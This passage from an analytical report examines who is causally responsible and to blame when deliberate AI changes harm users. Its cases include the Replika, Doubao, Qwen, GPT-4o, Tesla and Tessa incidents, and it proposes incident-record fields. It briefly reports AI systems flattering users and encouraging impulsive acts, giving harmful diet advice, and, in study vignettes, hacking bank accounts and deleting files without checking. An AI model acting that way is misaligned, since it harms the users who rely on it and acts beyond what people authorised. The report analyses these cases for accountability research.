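De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and three colleagues carried out five studies, the first two of which measured attachment. In a survey of 101 users from Reddit, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. In the second study, 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. They gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Both groups came from online communities of enthusiasts, so they were probably more attached than typical users.

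The third study compared 12,793 posts in Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023, dividing them at 3 February.

| Measure | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 | 321 |

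The researchers also looked at the same weeks of 2022, in case posts are always more negative in February, and at another Replika update in June 2023, in case users complain equally about every update. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal, but fell by 1 point in the 2022 comparison and by 4 points after the June update. This is good evidence that something specific to February 2023 upset people.

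The mental health figures are less certain. A fivefold rise would give an excess fraction of 80%, but the earlier period had only four such posts, and a conventional confidence interval for the ratio runs from just under 2 to nearly 14. The choice of denominator also matters, because the number of these posts per day rose about twentyfold. Neither figure measures the rate of illness among users, since one unhappy person can write many posts and contented people may write none.

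The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems. Only 34 mentioned such problems explicitly, but 32 blamed changes to the Replika. A person's own explanation can be wrong, but it is better evidence of what caused that person's problems than timing alone.

Luka was also moving users to larger language models that month, and some users complained that their companions had become worse at ordinary conversation or had told them they were no longer a couple. The study can't separate the effects of the new models from those of the filters. It notes that Luka may have adjusted the filters several times, and reports that the first update had the largest effect.

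*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites the fivefold rise as causal evidence. But De Freitas and colleagues write that the Reddit study cannot establish causation, and they ran experiments to test for it. In the fourth study, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either that their companion had become cold and rejected them or that it had not changed. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version.

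| Imagined update | No way back | Option to return |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The figures are average expected mourning on the 100-point scale. The option reduced mourning over a cold companion by about 12 points, but much remained. It also made people slightly sadder when nothing had changed, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference.

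In the fifth study, 302 people imagined that an AI companion had improved or stayed the same. Mourning averaged 14 if nothing changed, 21 if the companion became better with language, and 40 if it could now talk to thousands of people and be in love with hundreds of them.

These experiments support the general claim that changing a companion's personality causes users to expect to grieve. They don't show how many users would become ill, because all the participants were imagining the loss.

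### What China's rules forbid

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication. Xinhua (2026) lists customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research among the uses not covered.

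The Measures forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Companies may not pander to users of any age so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. If a company thinks a user relies too heavily on its platform, it must send that user a reminder every two hours. Companies must also detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis.

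So an adult could still have an AI partner, but the company offering one had to avoid encouraging dependence, and it is hard to know what counts as encouraging it. The Chinese law article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for defining concepts poorly and for not making clear which companies have which duties.

### The Chinese shutdowns

Tencent removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that the chatbot's custom characters would go offline on 15 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Alibaba announced on 4 July that Qwen's humanlike and user-made characters would be disabled on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July. Sixth Tone gives 15 July as the date for Qwen's companions, so a record should include both dates.

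The companies had 96 days between the publication of the rules and their start. Doubao gave its users 12 days' notice, and Qwen gave as few as 6. Qwen's users lost their characters' settings and old conversations. Doubao's users could view their data until 15 October and transfer characters to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. But the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users doubted that the transferred characters would be the ones they knew, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

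ByteDance closed the Doubao feature on the day the Measures took effect. Its notice attributed the closure to "product function adjustments", but the date is better evidence of the cause. Alibaba's timetable also suggests that it was responding to the Measures. Without them, both companies would probably have kept their companions running that week. Tencent's case is less clear, because it acted two weeks early and Sixth Tone reports that companies had already been tightening their services, mainly over sexually suggestive chats.

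The evidence of distress is thinner than for Replika and comes mostly from interviews and social media. ABC News reported that Li Linlin, 24, cried for days over an AI boyfriend with whom she had exchanged about 700,000 words. Sixth Tone interviewed a 24-year-old student surnamed Li who had spent two years talking to a video game character, sometimes for more than five hours a day. They may be the same person, so an investigator should check before counting them as two cases. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest or tried to rebuild their companions elsewhere from saved chats.

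A second woman in Sixth Tone's report, surnamed Chen, modelled a Doubao character on her former boyfriend and exchanged over 35,000 messages with it. She grieved when it disappeared, but she also described her use as an addiction that had made her cling to the past, which is the harm the Measures target.

### GPT-4o, with no regulator

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many in terms similar to those Replika's users had used, and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. No regulator had ordered either withdrawal, but by 2026 OpenAI was facing lawsuits over GPT-4o's behaviour, so the second withdrawal took place under some legal pressure.

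The August episode shows that users can grieve for a model when a company replaces it for commercial reasons, but it can't show whether the regulators contributed in Italy or China. In TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025), Kuyda argues that changing the model in an established relationship angers users more than a hardware upgrade does. Her company was still running a model from 2020 for users who refused to switch.

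### How much choice the rules left

| Users | What the regulator required | What the company did | What else it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika in Italy | Stop processing their data at once | Blocked the service | Hardly anything |
| Replika elsewhere | Nothing | Removed erotic role-play without notice | Kept it for adults |
| Doubao and Qwen, minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Closed the feature | Ended it with more notice |
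| Doubao and Qwen, adults | Warnings, crisis help, no fostering of dependence | Closed the feature | Kept it with identity checks |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Nothing | Withdrew the model | Kept offering it |

Other Chinese companion apps, including ByteDance's own Maoxiang, stayed open after 15 July, required identity checks and took in people leaving Doubao and Qwen. Closing was therefore a choice, though an understandable one for a general assistant. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in June, and checking which of them were children or growing dependent would have been a lot of work for one feature.

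### Regulator, company or design

The case for holding the regulator responsible is strongest in Italy, where the order left no lawful way to keep the service running. It is also strong in China, because officials who write a vague rule against encouraging dependence can expect cautious companies to drop the product. A shutdown by ByteDance or Alibaba is therefore a predictable response to the Measures. Outside Italy, the case against the Garante is weak, because its order required nothing there and Luka may have acted for other reasons.

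The regulators were trying to prevent real harms, such as Replika sending sexual replies to children. Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussing China's draft rules, explains that policy circles there often cited the Character.AI case, which involved a teenager's suicide, although China had not yet had such a highly publicised incident. Nobody has measured how many people the rules protected. A large number wouldn't change the finding that a shutdown hurt someone else, but it would bear on whether the regulator was wrong to act.

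The best evidence about how the companies complied is what they knew and how little they did about it. When the podcast's host asked Kuyda whether she had expected an outcry, she said "We knew it", and recalled that users had reacted furiously years earlier when Replika took away a choice of profile pictures. ByteDance and Alibaba had three months to prepare people. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that platforms should let users mourn, save their memories and move their characters.

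The Measures may have covered these changes. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that they include security requirements for upgrading and ending a service. If so, those requirements took effect the day Doubao closed its characters, five days after Qwen disabled its humanlike ones.

It is less certain how much a gentler ending would have helped. De Freitas and colleagues found that the option to return reduced expected mourning but did not eliminate it, and they did not test advance notice. Users also disagree about what hurt. Li minded that she never got to say goodbye, whereas a Replika user quoted by giovanh thought shutting the service down completely would have been less damaging than filters that made his companion reject him. The decision to remove the feature probably caused more of the grief than the lack of warning did, at least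 among people as attached as those in these studies.

The earlier design made that attachment possible. Replika sold romantic relationship settings by subscription, advertised "NSFW pics", and marketed itself as a companion who is "Always here to listen and talk." Its former head of AI told Tong that the company emphasized sexual content after seeing that it raised subscriptions. Kuyda disputes this. *Alignment Is Not Enough* describes an analysis of 582 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 that found emotional dependence well before the removal. On this view, the company promised a permanence that no software company can deliver, and some later update was bound to break the promise. The fifth experiment gives this some support, since people expected to mourn even when the change was an improvement.

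If the baseline is a world without Replika, the design is a but-for cause of all the grief, but that baseline also excludes the benefits. De Freitas and colleagues review studies in which users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, and one that found experimental evidence of reduced loneliness. If the baseline is the January 2023 version, the design was the same before and after the removal, so it can't explain why so many people became distressed in February. An investigator of the removal should therefore treat the attachment as a condition that made the harm possible and foreseeable. If someone alleges that the dependence was itself an injury, the investigator should examine the design separately, with its own baseline.

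## Dividing responsibility among several parties

Tests of causation can show that a regulator, a company and an earlier design all helped to cause one harm, but they can't show what percentage each contributed. Suppose a forest is so wet that it burns only if lightning strikes and somebody also drops a match. Without the match there would have been no fire, so the person who dropped it caused the whole fire. The same is true of the lightning, so the two contributions add up to 200%. The same problem arises with the garden chain's edit and its missing Portuguese test, since the customer would have been unhurt without the edit or with the test.

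The total can also be zero, as it is when the but-for test is applied to the two companies that each removed part of the wellbeing app's safeguard. Neither total is a mistake, because causes don't divide a harm into shares. Percentages that add up to 100 must have another basis, and anyone who quotes them should state it.

### Counting the other changes

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the factor becomes a but-for cause. A factor that isn't a cause gets 0. In the paper's main example, a candidate wins an election 6–5. The candidate would have lost if any one of the six winning voters had switched sides, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each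 voter has a degree of 1/6.

The pharmacy's update, in which any two of three components were enough to stop the referrals, gives these figures:

| Components released | Other changes needed (k) | Degree of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ |

With all three released, A becomes a but-for cause once somebody removes B or C, so k is 1. An engineer can work out from the degree how many components to remove, but rescaling each row to 100% would lose that information. Each component would get 50% in the first row and 33% in the second, and those figures don't show that removing one component restores the referrals in the first row but not in the second.

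In the wellbeing app, the supplier and the deployer each have a degree of 1/2.

The degree of responsibility, like the finding of causation, depends on the model. The clinic's administrator, who switched the chatbot by hand before the midnight update could run, has a degree of 1 if the investigator may hold the update inactive, as the definition of causation allows. But that means imagining that the update is waiting, nobody has cancelled it, and it still doesn't install. If the investigator rules this out as unrealistic, the waiting update must be removed. That counts as one change, so the administrator's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same ambiguity in the story of Suzy and Billy's rocks.

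Halpern later called this "admittedly a naive definition", mainly because it counts changes regardless of their size. Suppose one voter controls a block of 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both back the winner. If the first voter can split the block, the second gets a degree of 1/2, because one change (an even split) would make the single vote decisive. By the same reasoning, a deployer's trivial edit could score half as much as a supplier's complete retraining. Halpern suggests weighting the variables, but then somebody has to choose the weights. He also suggests halving the degree with each further change needed, so that k changes give 1/2^k. For the pharmacy's three components the result is still 1/2, but for the 11–0 election it is 1/32 instead of 1/6.

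The evidence doesn't show which formula is correct. Halpern cites experiments in which people seemed to assign responsibility roughly by the original rule, and later experiments suggesting that they also consider how many ways a factor could have become decisive. An investigator can avoid the dispute by reporting k instead of the fraction, for example by writing that "one other component would also have had to be removed".

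### What a party had reason to expect

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility that a party should have expected its action to have, given the information available beforehand. To calculate it, one multiplies the party's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible by the probability of that situation, then adds up the results.

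Suppose a manager at the garden chain has to approve the shorter prompt and thinks there is a 2% chance that it will drop a warning and that a customer will get hurt as a result. The edit's degree of responsibility would be 1 if that happened and 0 otherwise.

Degree of blame = 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

Then an engineer writes that the warnings disappear when customers ask in Portuguese. The manager now puts the risk at 20% but approves the prompt anyway.

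Degree of blame = 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.20

The edit, the injury and the degree of responsibility, which is 1, are the same with or without the engineer's message, but the blame is ten times higher with it.

A party's blame is also lower when it expects others to contribute. Suppose the person who wrote component A of the pharmacy's update saw a 20% risk of lost referrals, made up of a 10% chance that one other component would be present and a 10% chance that both would. The degree of blame is then 0.10 × 1 + 0.10 × 1/2, or 0.15.

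If the manager never opened the engineer's message, the manager's blame is 0.02 based on what they believed and 0.20 based on what they would have believed after reading it. Chockler and Halpern treat actual beliefs as relevant to intent, while what a party should have believed may matter more for liability. In their example, a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on the doctor's own beliefs, but high based on the beliefs of a doctor who had read the literature and checked the patient. The estimate a party makes after the accident would be higher still, and a reviewer who uses it is judging by hindsight.

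People can be to blame for a harm they did not cause. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, though nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, the rival garden chain can bear some blame for its untested edit, even though the edit made no difference because its customer never read the answer.

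Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a party's intentions and the alternatives it had. A company that accepts a 20% risk to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide gets the same score, 0.20, as one that accepts that risk to make answers shorter. The score estimates what a party could expect, so somebody still has to judge whether the change was worth the risk. Investigators will usually have to work with a rough range, because few companies write down a probability before a release.

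### Fault shares

A court or jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, called its fault share. The shares must add up to 100% because they divide a single sum of damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the main American rules with an injury worth $100,000, for which the victim is 1% at fault, company A 1% and company B 98%.

| Rule | What the victim can collect |
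|---|---|
| Comparative fault, with each company paying its own share | $1,000 from A and $98,000 from B |
| Comparative fault, with joint and several liability | $99,000 in total, all of it from A if the victim prefers |
| Contributory negligence | Nothing, because the victim was partly at fault |

Under comparative fault, the victim's own share of the fault reduces the award. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole award from any one of the liable companies, which matters most when the others can't pay. Many states compromise by setting thresholds, for example barring victims who are at least 50% at fault from recovering anything, or making a defendant pay the whole award only if its share of the fault reaches 51%.

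*Benavides v. Tesla* is an example of fault divided by percentage, although it concerned a car's design and not an update. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

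Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's 33% share is $42.57 million, which the news report *Benavides v. Tesla* divides into $19.47 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The judgment doesn't require Tesla to pay McGee's 67%, about $86 million. McGee had already settled with the families. Under full joint and several liability, the families could have pursued Tesla for his share too, probably minus whatever he had paid them. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, as punishment rather than as a share of the loss, for a total of $242.57 million.

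The 67% and 33% reflect how badly McGee and Tesla behaved, not how much each contributed causally to the harm. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury found that both the defect in Autopilot and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm. If the crash required both, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The effect of the split also depends on who is suing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that a driver who was 67% at fault and sued over his own injuries would have collected nothing in most states.

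Tesla maintains that McGee alone was to blame. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which seems not to have ruled by early December. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensatory damages.

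*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was overriding the safety features by pressing the accelerator. This argument depends largely on the choice of baseline. The families compared the car with one that had three more features: limits on where Autopilot could run, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Compared with other cars of the time, the design may have made no difference. If the appeals court accepts that comparison, Tesla's share of responsibility could fall from 33% to nothing, even if no one disputes the facts of the crash.

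### Tessa and the charity that hadn't heard

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa is a better example of a deliberate change, because NEDA, the charity that offered it, denies knowing about the upgrade that Cass says their contract covered. Suppose a user followed the chatbot's diet advice and became seriously ill.

Cass's upgrade, NEDA's decision to offer the chatbot, and the user's decision to follow its advice were each but-for causes of that illness, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. NEDA's ignorance doesn't change its degree of responsibility, since an organisation can help cause a harm through a product it misunderstands.

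Ignorance does affect blame. Suppose that anyone who knew about the generative feature should have seen a 10% risk of such an illness, and that anyone who thought Tessa still chose among prewritten replies would have put the risk at 0.1%. These figures are invented. Cass knew what it had added, so its degree of blame is 0.10 throughout. NEDA's depends on its position:

| NEDA's position | Blame by what it knew | Blame by what it should have known |
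|---|---|---|
| It had no way to find out | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Ordinary care would have told it | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| It knew | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If NEDA had no way to find out, its blame is a hundredth of Cass's. If it could easily have found out, the two are equally to blame by the standard that usually matters for liability. An investigator would therefore want the contract, any notices Cass sent, and evidence of whether anyone at NEDA tried the Tessa chatbot after the upgrade. NEDA should have done some checking, because it was sending people with eating disorders to Tessa while it closed its helpline.

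A supplier can also be more at fault if it doesn't tell its customer about a change. If NEDA would have refused the upgrade, as its chief executive says, telling NEDA would have prevented the illness. Cass's failure to do so was then a further but-for cause, provided that Cass had a duty to tell NEDA. If Cass is right about the contract, it may have had no such duty, and NEDA had accepted upgrades that it then failed to keep track of.

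Ignorance also excuses a party only until it learns of the problem. If NEDA had left Tessa online for a month after seeing screenshots of the diet advice, instead of acting within a day, it could not have used ignorance to excuse harm to anyone who fell ill during that month.

The users knew the least of any party and had no reason to think the chatbot had changed. Someone who follows advice from an eating-disorder charity's chatbot is using it as intended. A user who ignored a clear warning might bear a small share of the responsibility, but it is hard to see why other users should bear any.

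Suppose a jury that believed NEDA would assign 85% of the fault to Cass and 15% to NEDA, while a jury that believed Cass would assign 50% to each. On a loss of $100,000, NEDA's share would be $15,000 with the first jury and $50,000 with the second. Under joint and several liability, however, the user could collect the full $100,000 from NEDA in either case, and NEDA would have to recover Cass's share from Cass. A deployer that didn't know about a change is therefore much better protected where each party pays only its own share.

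### How people divide it in practice

Jurors and readers of incident reports don't calculate degrees of blame. Two experiments from 2026 show some of what they do instead.

Carro and Lagnado gave people in Britain and the United States stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts for a user. Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, and the ratings usually added up to more than 100. They rated the user or the AI system as more of a cause depending on which had chosen the hacking.

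Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that in some stories the AI gave the order and a person did the hacking. People rated a human who gave the order at 82 and an AI that gave the same order at 56. They rated a human who carried out the order at 84 and an AI that did so at 62. Because the acts were identical, these gaps of more than 20 points reflect what people think of humans and machines.

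Another study added the developer to the parties being judged, with about 80 people reading each of two versions. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other, the developer had skipped the tests. People rated the developer as highly causal in both, with no significant difference in causality or blame. If blame depended on what a developer actually knew, the two developers would be blamed to different degrees, but if it depended on what they should have known, they might not be. The versions also differed in the user's request, which was for hacking in the first and only for money in the second, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

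Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. Splitting the AI into parts had a similar effect. When the story described a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out, the causal rating of a user who had asked only for money fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. So a report that names five components of an update may lead readers to assign a smaller role to the people who approved it.

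Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and assign percentages of fault that added up to 100. Each participant read two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again among the other three.

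Of the 190 people whose answers passed the attention checks in both stories, 69 (36%) had given the AI some of the fault at least once. They did so most often in the manuscript and data stories, where the deployer had contributed to the harm. Three participants gave the same first answer to the manuscript story and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
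| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One rescaled the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault from the deployer to the others | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) then raised the share of the victim, the user or both by more than a small margin. Much of this increase was rescaling, as in the third row of the table. Measured against rescaled shares, fault moved to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). The right figure depends on whether the deployer should take on the AI's whole share, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to that view.

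The choice can greatly change how much a party owes. Suppose the manuscript case involved a loss of $100,000 in a state where a defendant with at least 51% of the fault can owe the whole award. If the deployer had 55% of the fault, it could owe $90,000, which is the full loss minus the victim's own 10% share. At 47% it would owe $47,000, and at 30% it would owe $30,000.

The weight-loss story is the most similar to the Tessa case. A friend passes on a diet plan written by an AI, and the victim, who has had kidney problems, ignores advice to see a doctor. Once participants could no longer blame the AI, they assigned the victim 64% of the fault on average. This figure can't be applied to Cass or NEDA, because the researchers wrote the story so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. It does suggest that jurors would have little sympathy for people who take a chatbot's diet advice.

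The participants also learned how the legal rules would turn their percentages into money. Only 10 of 258 answers then crossed a threshold, versus 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One person moved the victim from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's claim, and repeated the earlier explanation almost word for word. The participants read short stories online, without lawyers or other jurors, so a real jury may behave differently.

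Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. This would help a victim when fault shifts from the AI to a user who cannot pay, but they say it would not help in the 23 answers (24%) where fault shifted only to the victim.

### Can the model carry a share?

An AI system cannot bear a share of legal responsibility, because nobody can sue it, and under California's AB 316 other parties cannot use its autonomy as a defence. It is harder to decide whether some of the fault is still the system's, which would make it unfair to hold a person responsible for that part.

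In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold people responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. The maker and operator of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, so Matthias argued that neither can fairly be held responsible for it, and nor can the machine. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some harms.

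The usual reply is that the share belongs to those who control the system. A developer that can't predict a particular answer can still decide whether to release a version, how widely to test it and when to withdraw it. The reply is especially strong for deliberate changes, because the company had already observed the earlier version's behaviour and in most cases could have kept that version. A system that keeps learning from its users without any new decision fits Matthias's argument better, though somebody decided to let it keep learning.

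A company can control a release without knowing its consequences. If the garden chain had tested in every language and still missed some stranger gap, everyone's degree of blame would be close to 0, even though the release had put the customer in hospital. Matthias is right that nobody may deserve blame for such a harm, but the law can make a company pay without blaming it. One argument for strict product liability is that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over all its customers.

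Another approach treats the AI like an employee, whose fault the law adds to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, which put the employer at 64%, above the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Applying this approach to AI would always produce the result in the second row of the table above.

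The comparison has a weakness because, on most accounts, an AI system, unlike an employee, can't be careless. When jurors give an AI 15% of the fault, that share may therefore stand for something else. One participant blamed the AI for repeating confidential text but added that "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Another gave the AI 65% because it had deleted files without checking with anyone. Both were describing something that a company could have designed differently, and in such cases the AI's share belongs to the company. If the 15% stands for bad luck, it isn't fault, and it is better to rescale the other shares.

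People still seem to hold developers responsible when a machine acts on its own. Carro and Lagnado found that participants rated the developer as highly causal even when the AI had chosen the hacking, and they note that this fits poorly with the idea of a responsibility gap. However, their result is about whom people blame, while Matthias's claim was about whether the blame would be fair.

"Those who control the system" may be several organisations. For discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions tells courts to determine the relative fault of developers and deployers. It doesn't settle what counts as control when a supplier changes a model that another organisation offers. To divide fault between users and developers, Yao looks at who controlled the means, what the user had authorised and who relied on whom. For an update, the investigator can ask who chose the change,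 who could have tested it and who could have reversed it. In Tessa's case, Cass appears to have chosen the upgrade and was the party able to reverse it. NEDA had some control because it could try out the chatbot and take it offline, but it could hardly use that control to stop a change it hadn't heard of.

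## How to write the cause into an incident record

An investigator may find that Cass's upgrade produced Tessa's diet advice, and that no outsider can tell whether NEDA agreed to the upgrade. Existing incident taxonomies have no place for either finding because none has a field for a decision to change a system. The fields proposed below would fill that gap. They are based on the tests of causation and on the difficulty coders have with cases like Replika's, and no database has tried them.

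Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a reporting template with fields for the model's version, the dates and the suspected contributing factors. Reporters can mark a date or a number of victims as known, estimated or unknown. But the template has no field for who decided on a change or why. The closest options are tick-boxes for "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps".

### The fields

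- The change. The record gives what changed, when it reached users and which version resulted. A date can settle a claim by itself, as it does for the GPT-4o update and Adam Raine's death. Two changes within days of each other, like xAI's in July 2025, need separate entries.
- Who decided. This is the organisation that chose the change and could have refused it. It may not be the one that runs the system or the one whose name is on the product.
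- What prompted the decision. An order, a lawsuit, complaints or a commercial aim could all go here, with a note of how much choice the prompt left.
- The baseline. Writing it down shows when two coders disagree only about the comparison and not about the facts.
- The harm. Distress and illness go on separate lines, because the evidence for them usually differs. If nobody has established an injury, the record should state that.
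- The evidence for the link, graded. There are two links, from the change to what the system did and from there to the harm. A single grade would hide a strong first link joined to a weak second one.
- Whether somebody intended the change.
- Whether anybody foresaw the harm. This is separate from intention, and a "yes" needs evidence that dates from before the release.
- Intervening acts, such as a deployer's decision to keep offering the system or a user's decision to act on an answer. If a regulator moved first, the company's own decision belongs here too.
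- Model behaviour. The record describes what the system did as the mechanism of the harm and does not list the system among the parties. CSET, reviewing cases from the AI Incident Database, warns that prevention aimed only at models can neglect harms from integration and failures of human oversight. A record that stops at the model's behaviour encourages that kind of prevention.
- Related incidents, with the type of relation. "Prompted by", "same change" and "similar harm" mean different things, and a bare link conveys none of them.

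Four grades of evidence seem enough. "Established" means a controlled comparison supports the link between the change and the harm, or nobody disputes it. "Inferred" means a reversal, a clear mechanism or a comparison between periods makes other explanations unlikely. "Suggestive" covers timing alone and people's own accounts of what hurt them. "Alleged" means a party claims the link and nothing else supports it.

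Some fields in an incident record will never be filled in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes information that editors can't get from information that nobody can. A company may hold the logs, but nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the system. The paper points out that similar uncertainty hasn't stopped incident reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. A coder should be able to enter "unknown" without considering the record a failure.

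### Four incidents, recoded

The Replika column covers users outside Italy. The loss of the service inside Italy was a different change with a different cause, and would get its own record.

| Field | GPT-4o update | Replika | Doubao and Qwen | Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change | New post-training, released 24–25 April 2025 | Erotic role-play removed, early February 2023 | Companion characters closed, 10–15 July 2026 | Generated answers added, in or before 2023 |
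| Who decided | OpenAI | Luka | ByteDance; Alibaba | Cass; whether NEDA agreed is in dispute |
| What prompted it | Aim of using feedback, memory and fresher data | In dispute: Italian order or the company's own plan | New rules, which left adult companions lawful | Unknown |
| Baseline | Previous GPT-4o | January 2023 version | Adult companions kept, with identity checks | Prewritten replies only |
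| Harm | Flattery and support for impulsive acts; no injury established | Distress; some reports of suicidal thoughts | Grief; lost conversations | Diet advice to a woman with a history of eating disorder; no illness established |
| Evidence, change to behaviour or loss | Established | Established | Established | Inferred |
| Evidence, behaviour or loss to harm | None for injury | Inferred for distress, suggestive for illness | Suggestive | None for illness |
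| Change intended? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Cass |
| Harm foreseen? | Flattery yes, serious harm unclear | Probably, for distress | No dated evidence | No dated evidence |
| Intervening acts | Users acting on the answers | Luka's choice, if the order prompted it | The companies' choice to close | NEDA offering the chatbot; users following the advice |
| Model behaviour | Agreed with users and encouraged them | Refused advances it used to accept | None | Wrote weight-loss advice |
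| Related incidents | Raine's death: same model name, earlier date | Italian order: possible prompt | Replika: similar harm | None found |

A company made the decision in every column, including the two in which a government had acted first. That doesn't rule out government responsibility, so the row for what prompted the change records the government's action, and the row for intervening acts records the company's choice. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists a duty to notify users before ending a service. It also lists burdens on providers that keep operating, such as filing a safety assessment on reaching a million registered users. Those burdens may have influenced a company with one companion feature inside a very large app, though neither ByteDance nor Alibaba has said so.

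The "model behaviour" row is empty for Doubao and Qwen, so it would be hard to record the case in a scheme like CSETv1, even though the companies' notices document the change.

A single grade would have hidden a difference between the two rows of evidence. With the GPT-4o update and Tessa, the bad behaviour is well documented, but nobody has established an injury. With Replika and the Chinese companions, a change that worked as the company intended plainly hurt people. This may be partly because people notice a loss and protest, whereas someone nudged into a bad decision by a flattering chatbot may never connect the two. If so, a count based on such records would make removals look more harmful, relative to bad updates, than they are.

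The fields also leave gaps. The Tessa column doesn't show what prompted the upgrade, which is the obvious thing to ask Cass. Sidhu and colleagues' template defines the end of an incident as the date the system returned to normal functioning, but Doubao's companions have no such date because the closure became the normal state. A better field would record when the harm stopped or when someone offered a remedy.

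These four incidents test only whether the fields can record the facts. They were chosen because each followed a deliberate change, so they can't show how common such incidents are.

### Should a record name anyone?

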